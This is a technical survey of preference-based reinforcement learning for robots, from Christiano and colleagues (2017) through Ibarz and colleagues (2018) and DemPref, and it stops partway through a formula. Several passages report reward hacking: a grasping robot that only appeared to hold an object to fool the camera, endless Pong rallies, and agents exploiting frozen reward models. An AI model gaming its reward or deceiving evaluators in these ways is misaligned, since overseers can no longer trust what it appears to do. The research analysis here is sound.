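# Preference-based reinforcement learning for robots, from Christiano et al. (2017) to PEBBLE, SURF and their successors

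## Reward functions, robots and learning from comparisons before 2017

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot, real or simulated, from a person's choices between examples of its behaviour. The person watches two examples and picks the better one, repeating this tens, hundreds or thousands of times. An algorithm turns the choices into a numerical score for behaviour and then trains the robot to score well, so nobody has to write a formula for good behaviour. A closely related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, now helps to train large language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2025) traces many of its fundamental techniques to control and robotics.

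### Policies, rewards and stored experience

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At every time step, a robot receives an observation, such as its joint angles or a camera image, and responds with an action, such as a set of motor torques. The policy is the function that maps observations to actions. A reward function scores each step with a single number, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the sum of these numbers. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard formulation, in which a discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

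Training can take millions of steps, and reusing the data from those steps usually saves a good deal of robot time. On-policy algorithms learn only from data collected with the current policy, so after each update they discard it and collect more. Off-policy algorithms also learn from older experience, which they keep in a replay buffer. Each record in the buffer holds an observation, an action, the reward and the next observation, and the algorithm can use it many times. But if the reward function is being learned along with the policy, the stored rewards become out of date when that function changes.

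### Why rewards for robots are hard to write

The outcome of a board game provides a reward, but someone has to write the reward function for a robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which this is difficult. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and no sensor directly measures whether a table is clean. An engineer can add instruments, such as a switch on a drawer or cameras that track markers on an object, but has to do this again for every task, and the instruments still measure a stand-in for success.

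When a reward function measures a stand-in for the real goal, a robot can score highly without doing what anyone wanted. This is called reward exploitation or reward hacking. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, and that may therefore cover the dirt up.

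Their survey covers three further problems. First, a reward usually has to guide the robot as well as define the goal. An arm that is rewarded only when the drawer is open may move around for a very long time without earning any reward, so engineers add points for moving the hand toward the handle, and then have to make sure that the arm does not learn to hover there instead of opening the drawer. Second, some outcomes should carry an infinite penalty, such as the death of a patient in a drug-dosing problem, but the algorithms need a finite number, and any finite number is arbitrary. Third, if speed, smoothness and energy use all matter, someone has to decide how much weight to give each, typically by training with several sets of weights and comparing the results.

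Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. But the demonstrator must be able to produce the behaviour with the robot's body, and Christiano and colleagues point out that this is hard when the robot has many joints and a very non-human shape. A person who could never steer a six-legged robot by hand may still see at once which of two gaits is better.

### From a choice to a reward

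Something has to connect such choices to a reward. Take two segments, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, each a short run of consecutive observations and actions. A reward model $\hat r$, these days a neural network, gives every observation and action a score. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the rating system used in chess, then supplies the chance that a labeller prefers the first segment:

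$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Suppose the scores of the first segment sum to 2.0 and those of the second to 1.0. The exponentials of these sums are 7.39 and 2.72, so the predicted chance that the labeller picks the first segment is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73.

Training then measures how badly the prediction fits the answer. For one label the cross-entropy loss is

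$$-y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that the labeller picks the first segment, and $y$ is 1 if the labeller does pick it, 0 if the labeller picks the second, and one half if the labeller calls a tie. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the labeller agrees with the model and picks the first segment, 1.31 if the labeller picks the second, and 0.81 for a tie. Each training step raises the score of the chosen segment relative to the other, and the push grows with the surprise: it is proportional to 0.27 after the expected answer and to 0.73 after the unexpected one.

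Only the difference between the two sums enters the formula. Add 5 to the reward of every step and two segments of equal length gain the same amount, so no answer could ever reveal the change. The offset of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary. (It can still affect the policy if runs may end early, because a bonus on every step pays the robot to keep going.)

The scale of the reward does affect the formula's predictions. Doubling both sums in the example moves the prediction from 0.73 to 0.88, which amounts to assuming a labeller who errs less often. If the labeller never errs and the model already ranks every pair correctly, the loss keeps falling as the scale grows, so the labels don't determine the scale. Scale doesn't change which policy is best, because a policy that maximises a reward also maximises twice that reward. In practice, researchers set both offset and scale by convention.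 Christiano and colleagues normalise the learned rewards to zero mean and a constant spread before training the policy on them.

### Simulators and scripted teachers

Most tests of these methods use simulators, and three collections of tasks recur. The software library OpenAI Gym includes tasks in which jointed figures run, hop or balance in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The locomotion tasks in much of the later work come from the DeepMind Control Suite, also built on MuJoCo, in which two-legged and four-legged bodies have to stand, walk or run. Meta-world consists of manipulation tasks for a simulated arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button.

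Each task has its own reward function, which researchers hide from the learning algorithm and use afterwards to measure performance. They can also use it to replace the person with a scripted teacher, a program that answers each query by adding up the hidden true reward of the two segments and choosing the higher total. Christiano and colleagues call theirs a synthetic oracle. A scripted teacher answers instantly and for free, so a laboratory can repeat an experiment as often as it likes. It is also more consistent than any person, and it judges segments by the kind of summed reward that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Success with a scripted teacher shows that a method can recover a reward that somebody has already written. It is weaker evidence that the method will work on tasks for which nobody can write a reward, which were the reason for asking people.

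### Comparisons before deep networks

Researchers were training policies from comparisons, and having programs make the comparisons, before they applied deep learning to the method. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, aimed their method at swarms of small robots. An expert can hardly write a reward for one of these robots or demonstrate its part, because the goal is defined for the whole swarm, and simulators are unreliable because the robots differ from one another. In each round of the method, the robot performs a full run with some policy, an expert ranks the run against earlier ones, and an algorithm fits a score to the rankings. A random search over the policy's parameters then looks for a new candidate that scores well and differs from what the expert has already seen, and the process repeats.

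The score has to be a function of something, and the policy's own parameters turned out to be a poor choice. A small change in one weight of a network can make a robot turn left at an obstacle instead of right, after which the whole run is different. Akrour and colleagues instead logged the sensor and motor readings at each step, grouped similar readings into clusters, and described a run by the fraction of time it spent in each cluster. If $\psi(\tau)$ is that list of fractions for a run $\tau$, the score is a weighted sum,

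$$U(\tau) = w \cdot \psi(\tau)$$

with one weight per cluster. They found the weights with a ranking support vector machine, which asks that a preferred run outscore its rival by at least 1 and penalises any shortfall. For the pair of sums above, 2.0 and 1.0, that penalty is zero if the expert agrees and 2 if the expert does not.

They tested this in a simulated maze, with a robot whose eight infrared sensors reached only 6 cm, so all places far from a wall looked alike. Runs lasted 2,000 steps. The "expert" was a program that preferred the run that came closer to the goal or arrived there sooner. The robot reached the goal zone after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's rankings directly, without learning a score. The figure of 39 understates the labelling, because the expert placed each new run among all the previous ones, and a full ranking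 of 39 runs fixes the order of 741 pairs.

A year later Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced each ranking to one comparison with the best run so far and put more thought into which run to show. Many weight vectors $w$ are consistent with the answers already given. Under some of them a new run beats the current best, under the others it loses. The value of showing the new run is the expected score of whichever wins:

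$$\mathbb{E}_w[\max(w \cdot \psi(\tau_{\text{new}}),\; w \cdot \psi(\tau_{\text{best}}))]$$

Averaging over all those weight vectors is intractable, so Akrour and colleagues solved the support vector problem twice, once as if the new run had won and once as if it had lost, and weighted the two outcomes by how well each fitted the earlier answers. They tested the method on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to reach a hilltop, and on a simulated course of cancer treatment. In both, it matched inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert demonstration, after about 15 comparisons. A program again supplied the answers. In a separate test on artificial data, the method's advantage over choosing queries at random disappeared as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100, which suggests that it may help less with robots that have many joints.

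Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, came much closer to the later format. Their labeller compares short runs of two policies that start from the same state. They used the answers to infer a target policy rather than a reward. They assumed that the labeller has this policy in mind and prefers the run closer to what it would have done, and they kept a probability distribution over possible targets, which they updated with each answer. According to Wirth and colleagues, they tried two rules for choosing queries. One looks for pairs of policies that would behave very differently, and the other estimates how much an answer would shift the distribution. Wilson and colleagues reported that active selection could be substantially more efficient than random selection. The method's weak point is that it measures closeness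 by Euclidean distance between states, which Wirth and colleagues consider hard to use in high-dimensional continuous state spaces. Wilson and colleagues generated the answers from their own statistical model, and Christiano and colleagues doubted whether the method would work with real people.

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) accounts for users' mistakes. It assumes that a user always compares two runs correctly when they differ in quality by more than some threshold, and that below it the chance of error rises toward one half as the difference shrinks. The threshold is unknown, so the algorithm averages over its possible values. Unexpectedly, the simulated user made more mistakes when the algorithm underestimated the user's competence, because the algorithm learned more slowly and so kept showing poor runs that were hard to tell apart.

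Akrour and colleagues needed only two answers for balancing a pole on a cart, about 15 for keeping a bicycle upright, and 30 for a grid of 25 squares. So few were enough mainly because the features used to describe each run were chosen in advance. For the pole, these were nine features spread over its angle and speed, one of them close to the upright position. The physics was also estimated beforehand, from 33,000 recorded transitions. Two answers were then enough to put the most weight on the feature nearest to upright.

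They also trained a Nao, a 58 cm humanoid robot, to reach a target posture such as a raised hand. This took an average of 10 answers with 13 possible states and 24 with 20, over five runs. Wirth and colleagues report a more demanding physical test by Kupcsik and colleagues (2015), in which a robot arm learned to hand a bottle to a person who might be sitting, walking or running. The person's comparisons, sometimes with a rating from 1 to 10, trained the controller, and performance levelled off after about 80 policy updates. It remained unclear how many preferences this took and how far the result fell short of the best possible.

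In 2017, the same year as the deep-learning work, Sadigh, Dragan, Sastry and Seshia still used a linear reward in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. It was a weighted sum of features that the researchers had chosen, such as speed and position in the lane. They computed pairs of short driving trajectories from scratch, rather than picking them from a policy's runs, so that either answer would rule out as many of the remaining weight vectors as possible.

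### Why the linear methods did not scale

Christiano and colleagues say the 2012 and 2014 methods of Akrour's group assume rewards linear in hand-coded features, in problems with at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). "Hand-coded" is a little unfair, because the 2011 and 2012 methods found their features, which were clusters of sensor and motor readings, automatically. But a person still set how fine the clusters should be, and Akrour and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that the number of clusters grows exponentially with the fineness and with the underlying dimension of the readings. Eight short-range sensors and two motors already allowed for several hundred clusters. A camera image, or a body with dozens of degrees of freedom, would need far more clusters than any expert could help assign weights to.

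According to Wirth and colleagues, methods that search directly over policy parameters usually handle fewer than a hundred of them. The maze robot had 121 parameters and the cancer controller 397. Most methods that worked without a model of the physics could not reuse old experience. Two runs generally had to start from the same state to be compared.

Comparing whole runs also required a lot of watching. In the bicycle task, a single run could last 30,000 steps. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely, and they had noted from the start that an expert may like or dislike only a fragment of a run. A choice between two whole runs gives one bit of information and does not show which moment determined the choice. A few dozen such choices can be enough to learn a weighted sum over well-chosen features, but a neural network that starts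 without features needs many more. Because people won't watch thousands of complete runs, Christiano and colleagues trained their deep networks on comparisons of clips one or two seconds long.

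## 2017: Christiano and colleagues train deep networks from short clips

Short clips made each comparison much quicker to make. Christiano and colleagues, who worked at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, in less than ten times the human time. This was enough to train two deep networks together, a policy and a reward model, without hand-chosen features.

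### Three processes at once

The system runs three processes. In the first, the policy controls the robot, the reward model scores every step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of the scores. The second picks pairs of clips from the robot's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. The third refits the reward model to the answers received so far. None of them waits for the others, so the simulated robot keeps practising while the person is still deciding.

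The person can choose either clip, call a tie or click "can't tell". The program discards "can't tell" answers. In the robot tasks, a clip lasts 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 time steps depending on the robot. Unlike the runs that Wilson and colleagues compared, the two clips almost never start from the same state, so nobody has to put the robot into a chosen position. But one clip may show a robot struggling to its feet while the other shows a robot that was already running, so Christiano and colleagues told labellers to judge only what happened in the clip.

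For the robots, the algorithm that adjusts the policy is trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which comes from Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. It works in rounds. The robot runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience, and the algorithm then makes the actions that turned out better than average more likely. A large change is risky, because experience from the old policy gives little information about how a very different one would do. TRPO therefore looks for the best new policy within a fixed distance of the old one:

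$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right] \le \delta$$

Here $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ is the policy's probability distribution over actions in state $s$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Schulman and colleagues set the limit $\delta$ to 0.01 in their robot experiments. The algorithm also shortens each step until the estimated result improves, because without this check an occasional large step ruined the policy.

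Like any on-policy algorithm, TRPO needs a new batch of data after every update. Schulman and colleagues used batches of 50,000 simulated steps for a swimming robot and 1 million for a hopping or walking one. Over 200 updates, the hopping robot used 200 million steps.

Christiano and colleagues accepted this need for data because the reward changes whenever the reward model learns from new answers, and they expected algorithms of this type to cope with that. TRPO learns from each batch of experience only once, so it never reuses experience with outdated rewards. They kept the usual settings but added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random, because a policy that has settled on one way of moving rarely tries others, which is a problem if the reward later changes to favour one of them.

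### Fitting a reward model to a few hundred answers

The reward model for the robots was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. Christiano and colleagues started with the Bradley-Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss, then made several changes that had helped in early experiments.

Christiano and colleagues trained three networks and averaged their scores. If there are 700 labels, each network gets its own training set of 700, drawn at random with replacement, so some labels appear several times and others not at all. Networks trained on different samples make partly different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them out.

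The program normalises each network's scores before averaging them, because a network with much larger scores than the others would dominate the average. TRPO then receives rewards with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The scale of the rewards matters because the entropy bonus has a fixed weight, so it would have little effect if the rewards were much larger and would dominate if they were much smaller.

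A mistake in normalisation can stop the whole system from learning. Matthew Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes rebuilding the method as a side project, which took eight months instead of the planned three. For a couple of those months, his agents failed to learn because the rewards and image data were normalised incorrectly. He took so long to suspect the rewards because the reward model was predicting answers accurately throughout. Its accuracy depends only on which clip scores higher. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change that, but either can harm the policy's training.

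A network of this size has more than 4,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone, so it could memorise 700 answers without learning anything general. To guard against this, the program holds back a fraction 1/e of the labels, about 37%, from each network. These are presumably the labels left over from the draw with replacement, which misses the same share on average. A penalty on large weights discourages memorising, and the program adjusts it to keep the loss on the held-back labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A much higher ratio would be a sign of memorising, while a ratio near 1 would suggest that the penalty is too strong for the network to fit its training labels.

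Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller almost never errs when one clip is far better than the other. Real people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. So the reward model assumes that 10% of answers are random, with half of these going to each clip:

$$\hat P' = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

For two clips whose scores sum to 2.0 and 1.0, the 10% assumption only lowers the predicted chance from 0.73 to 0.71. It has a much larger effect when the labeller picks the wrong clip by mistake. Suppose the model scores one clip 5 points above the other and the labeller picks the lower one. Under the plain formula, the push to change the scores is 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. With the 10% assumption it is 0.11, because a slip is now a plausible explanation for the answer. However, a correct answer also has little effect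 when the model is confidently wrong.

### Which clips to show, and when

Training produces far more clips than anyone could watch, so the program has to choose which pairs to show. Christiano and colleagues had it draw ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed from the robot's latest behaviour. Each of the three networks predicts the probability that the person will prefer the first clip in a pair, and the program shows the person the pairs whose predictions have the highest variance across the networks. Many later methods also use this technique, called ensemble disagreement.

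If the networks predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is 0.11 and the pair has a good chance of being shown to the person. If all three predict 0.5, the variance is zero. Each network then gives the two clips equal odds of being preferred, and the person's answer would probably improve the predictions little.

Christiano and colleagues call choosing pairs by the networks' disagreement a crude approximation. They write that the choice would ideally depend on the expected value of the information in each answer, an idea they trace to the APRIL method of 2012. Disagreement can be a poor substitute because the networks may disagree about a pair that has no bearing on which policy is best.

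A quarter of the labels are for clips recorded before training, when the policy's weights are random. With a budget of 700 labels that is 175, the same number as in the sample command for RL-Teacher, the code OpenAI released for experiments of this kind. Clips of a robot moving at random aren't very informative, but without them the policy would have no sensible reward to maximise at the start.

The other labels arrive at a declining rate. After $T$ time steps of training, the rate as a fraction of its initial value is

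$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

The labeling rate falls to half its initial value after 2 million steps, a quarter after 6 million and a tenth after 18 million. On this schedule, 29% of the labels from the first 20 million steps would come in the first 2 million. Labels are concentrated early because the policy needs a decent reward model from the start, but some are collected later because the improving policy reaches states that the early clips didn't show. With real people the schedule was only approximate, because contractors worked at uneven rates.

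### Eight simulated robots

The main test used eight MuJoCo tasks from OpenAI Gym. In five of them (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant), a jointed body has to travel to the right. In Reacher, an arm has to keep its tip close to a red dot, and in the other two tasks a cart has to balance one or two poles. The team compared training on 700 human labels with training on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, and with TRPO trained directly on the true reward.

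Gym normally ends an episode when the robot falls over, so any positive reward per step teaches the robot to stay upright, whatever the labels are. To remove this hint before running the comparison, Christiano and colleagues made every episode run to its full length and replaced the early ending with a penalty in the hidden reward, which the robot could learn about only through the labels. They also dropped Gym's penalty for large motor torques, which a person watching a video can't see.

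With 700 labels, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight tasks, though its results varied more from run to run. With 1,400 synthetic labels it did slightly better than the true reward, which surprised the team. They suggest that the learned reward guides the robot better because it rewards any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. They also mention other possible explanations, such as small differences in reward scale or the entropy bonus, and their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

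Depending on the task, 700 human answers were worth between 350 and 700 synthetic ones. This estimate is rough because each task had only one run with human labels, while the curves for synthetic labels average five runs. An author labelled the clips for Reacher and Cheetah. On Hopper, one contractor departed from the schedule and the robot's progress was irregular.

A single run is weak evidence in this field. When Rahtz used the same settings to repeat a run that had worked on a very simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, only one of three copies succeeded.

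On the Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels did much better than synthetic ones, probably because of the instructions given to the contractors. They had to prefer the robot that was standing upright, or failing that the one whose centre was higher, and to consider speed only if the clips tied on posture. The hidden reward used to generate the synthetic labels also included a bonus for staying upright, but a less helpful one. The result is evidence that a good rule for labellers can beat a mediocre reward function. Because the people and the program used different criteria, it doesn't show that people judge clips better than programs do.

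The other tasks came with similar rules. For Hopper, contractors had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right or, if the clips were roughly tied, the one in which its centre was higher. Anyone who can write such a rule is close to being able to write a reward function. The eight tasks therefore test whether people can apply a known rule quickly and consistently enough to train a robot. They provide less evidence about goals that a labeller recognises but can't put into a rule.

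The tasks were also easy in that all eight reward functions are polynomials of at most degree two in the robot's observations. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reward model would have been enough, but they used a neural network so that the same method could handle more complex rewards.

They also tested the method on seven Atari games, using 5,500 human answers per game and replacing TRPO with A2C, another on-policy algorithm. The results were more mixed. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true score, but in Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on synthetic labels never matched that performance. In Qbert, an agent trained on human answers failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, an agent trained on human answers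 outperformed one trained on the true score with A3C, a close relative of A2C, because labellers gave credit for any progress toward overtaking a car.

### Behaviours without a reward function

The team then tried behaviours for which Gym has no reward. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned from 900 answers, given in under an hour, to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged robot, learned from 800 answers, also given in under an hour, to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 answers to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

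OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper, compares the backflip with a hand-written alternative. The team spent two hours writing this reward function:

$$r = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{effort} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

The main term rewards backward rotation. The factor in brackets raises the reward when the robot is high up, when its motors are working in the direction of movement, and when it is travelling backward. Somebody had to think of these terms and find weights for them. The robot trained on the formula performed a backflip, but OpenAI judged it "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons.

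These demonstrations come closest to the method's purpose, but they are the least carefully measured part of the work. Christiano and colleagues answered the comparisons themselves, so the labellers knew both the goal and the algorithm. They judged the results by eye and published videos, but did not count successful flips or ask outsiders to compare the results. The videos show that the method can produce behaviour that its users can recognise but would find awkward to specify. It remained unclear how reliably it does so, or whether a newcomer could get the same result with 900 answers. Labellers can also judge only what the camera shows, and in one of OpenAI's simulated grasping tasks the robot only appeared to hold the object.

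Rahtz's reproduction offers a little independent support. According to his code page, *learning from human preferences*, he used human answers to train an agent to stay alongside other cars in Enduro, and synthetic answers to train another to play Pong. His listed milestones include none of the robot tasks.

### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. On the robot tasks, they averaged five runs for each variant and used 700 synthetic labels, so these results show how the algorithm performs without human error.

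Collecting all the labels at the start made the results much worse. The early policy visits only some of the states that a better policy will reach, and the reward model's scores for the rest are only guesses. Training the policy then adds to the problem by steering the robot toward states with high scores, including those that are high by mistake.

In Pong, the result was an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. In DeepMind's post on the same work, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain that once feedback stops, the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations it has received no feedback on, and may set them too high. This could happen in Pong because an untrained player often misses the ball and seldom wins a point, so early comparisons are mostly between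 returning the ball and missing it. A reward model could learn from them that returning is good and missing is bad, and so treat an endless rally as perfect play. Had the labelling continued, people would also have compared rallies with points won, and their answers would have corrected the model.

Replacing the clips with single time steps also hurt performance on the robot tasks, and getting the same results would have taken many more comparisons. In general, a longer clip helped more per answer but less per frame, so the best length depends on how long people take to answer. Labellers needed a moment to understand any scene, so cutting clips to less than one or two seconds saved them hardly any time. For longer clips, answering time grew roughly in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose about the shortest length in that range.

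In another variant, the program reported the true total reward of each clip instead of comparing two clips, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimising the squared error. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, even though a number contains much more information than a choice between two clips. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the varying scale of the rewards. If one clip has a total of 100 and another a total of 1, a 10% error adds 100 to the loss for the first and 0.01 for the second. Training therefore mostly reduces the errors on clips with large totals, and the network may hardly learn to rank the others. With comparisons, every label contributes to the loss on a similar scale. In the Atari games, where the team clipped the rewards to a narrow range, neither kind of label was consistently better.

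This experiment used perfect scores from a program. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, especially in the robot tasks.

The most surprising result was that choosing queries at random worked better than ensemble disagreement on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to their crude measure of disagreement and don't investigate further. The pairs with the highest variance may resemble each other, so that answers to several of them give overlapping information. The rule for choosing queries was the least reliable part of the method, and the near-match with the true reward at 700 labels can't be credited to it.

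### The cost in answers and in experience

Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer a query. At that speed, 700 answers take 35 to 58 minutes, and the experiments with human labels needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours each. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues calculated that about 5,000 answers took five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing cost $25. They argued that reducing the number of answers further had limited benefit because the two costs were already comparable.

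That argument depends on experience being easy to collect, which it isn't on a physical robot, and on five hours of steady clicking being a small burden. But Leike and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the paper, wrote in their post that reviewing several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips was too much for real-world problems and that the number would have to come down.

According to OpenAI, the backflip policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience, simulated much faster than real time. The person saw 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, which add up to 45 minutes of video, or about 1% of what the robot did. A physical Hopper would have to practise continuously for almost three days, and somebody would have to pick it up when it fell, which would happen often at first.

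Much of this comes from the choice of TRPO, which needs new samples at every update. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, give this need as one reason deep reinforcement learning uses so much data, and write that it "quickly becomes extravagantly expensive" as tasks get harder. It may also waste human feedback, because a policy that improves slowly spends longer on mediocre behaviour, and the person uses some of their comparisons on clips of that behaviour. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, argue that the on-policy algorithms used in 2017 made poor use of human feedback because they made poor use of experience. PEBBLE keeps old experience and recomputes its rewards each time the reward model changes.

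## 2018 onwards: demonstrations added, and learned rewards exploited

One robot in OpenAI's 2017 post was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to move its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object in the video.

The deception arises without any part of the algorithm aiming at it. The labeller judges a flat video, in which a hand around an object can look much like a hand floating in front of it, so both get the same answers. The reward model then scores both highly, and the policy learns whichever is easier, probably the floating hand. OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. More answers would not have helped, because the labeller would have kept making the same mistake.

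The labels in the grasping task were wrong, but a policy can also exploit a reward model trained on correct labels, because labels cover only a small part of what a robot might do. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, whose main aim was to give the policy a better start.

### Demonstrations as a starting point

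Three of the 2017 authors worked on the project. They saw two weaknesses in learning from comparisons alone. An untrained policy acts at random, so the early clips vary little and a person can't convey much by choosing between them. Comparisons are also slow, conveying a few hundred bits per hour.

Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations, using three to nine recorded episodes by an expert player for each of nine Atari games. Their agent learns by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much reward will follow each of 18 possible actions, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The network is first trained to imitate the expert, and is penalized whenever its estimate for the expert's action does not exceed its estimate for every other action by at least 1. The agent then plays the game, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of 1.7-second clips from its play.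 The reward model is trained on these comparisons, and the agent trains on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the model. The agent then practices in the game for 50 million steps, during which the annotator makes up to 6,300 more comparisons.

In some experiments, the demonstrations also supplied labels. The program paired each clip from the first 500 queries with a random clip of the expert and labeled the expert's clip as preferred. This added 1,000 labels without human work, on the assumption that the expert always plays better than the imitator.

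Deep Q-learning is off-policy, so the agent keeps its experience in a replay buffer. To avoid outdated rewards, Ibarz and colleagues stored none and had the reward model score each record whenever the algorithm drew it from the buffer. This has much the same effect as the relabelling in PEBBLE three years later. They also stopped using ensemble disagreement to choose queries, because it did no better than random choice and slowed down the reward model.

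Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in at least seven of the nine games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. They helped most in games that require long exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels outscored one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A single demonstrated episode typically gave much of the benefit.

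However, poor demonstrations did harm. The expert was weak at Enduro and Breakout. In Enduro, the demonstrations held the agent back, and in Breakout, the automatic labels trained the reward model to give mediocre play higher rewards.

Most of these results come from a scripted teacher. When contractors answered the queries instead, performance was similar in most games, better in BeamRider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5% and 10% of the contractors' answers were mistakes, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. Their attempts to be helpful did more damage. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured clips in which the player hit the ball over clips in which it scored. The reward model then gave reward for hits, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised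 clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

### New agents on a frozen reward

To check the quality of the learned rewards, Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from their most successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. No new agent did significantly better than the original, although training should have been easier with a finished reward model from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. As training went on, the predicted reward rose steeply while the true score collapsed.

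The labels had covered less than 1% of the original agent's experience, so the reward model was extrapolating almost everywhere. Ibarz and colleagues also found that the model was less accurate over 25 steps than over 1,000, and that agents could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. For example, if a model gives the reward just before the character picks up a key, rather than at the pickup, the total over a normal game is about right, but an agent can collect the reward indefinitely by repeatedly approaching the key and backing away.

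The original agents sometimes found such loopholes too. Their scores dropped as the predicted reward rose, but usually recovered after the annotator saw clips of the new behaviour and rated them lower. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when labelling had stopped, as it had in the 2017 experiment that produced endless Pong rallies.

Any robot that trains on a learned reward can exploit it as the game-playing agents did, because its reward model has limited labels and its algorithm searches for high scores. The training procedure is harder to transfer to robots. At the agent's rate of about 15 steps per second, 50 million steps would take a physical robot 39 days without a break. The imitation penalty compares the expert's action with every alternative, which is simple for 18 joystick actions but not for motor torques that vary continuously. The method also needs the expert's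 actions, as *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) points out. A video of a person pouring tea contains no motor commands for a robot arm, so somebody would have to steer the arm through the task.

### Demonstrations and comparisons on a robot arm

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) designed DemPref for that situation in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. They considered the approach of Ibarz and colleagues impractical for physical robots because data from people controlling robots is so expensive. To save data, they went back to a linear reward over features chosen by the researchers, so the method only has to learn a short list of weights $w$.

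A person first steers the robot through the task. Remote controls are clumsy, and people don't always want a robot to act as they do (passengers may want a self-driving car to be less aggressive than they are at the wheel). DemPref therefore treats the demonstrations $\xi_i$ as rough evidence about the weights. It begins with all weight vectors of length at most 1 equally likely and updates their probabilities:

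$$P(w \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_i w \cdot \Phi(\xi_i)\Big)$$

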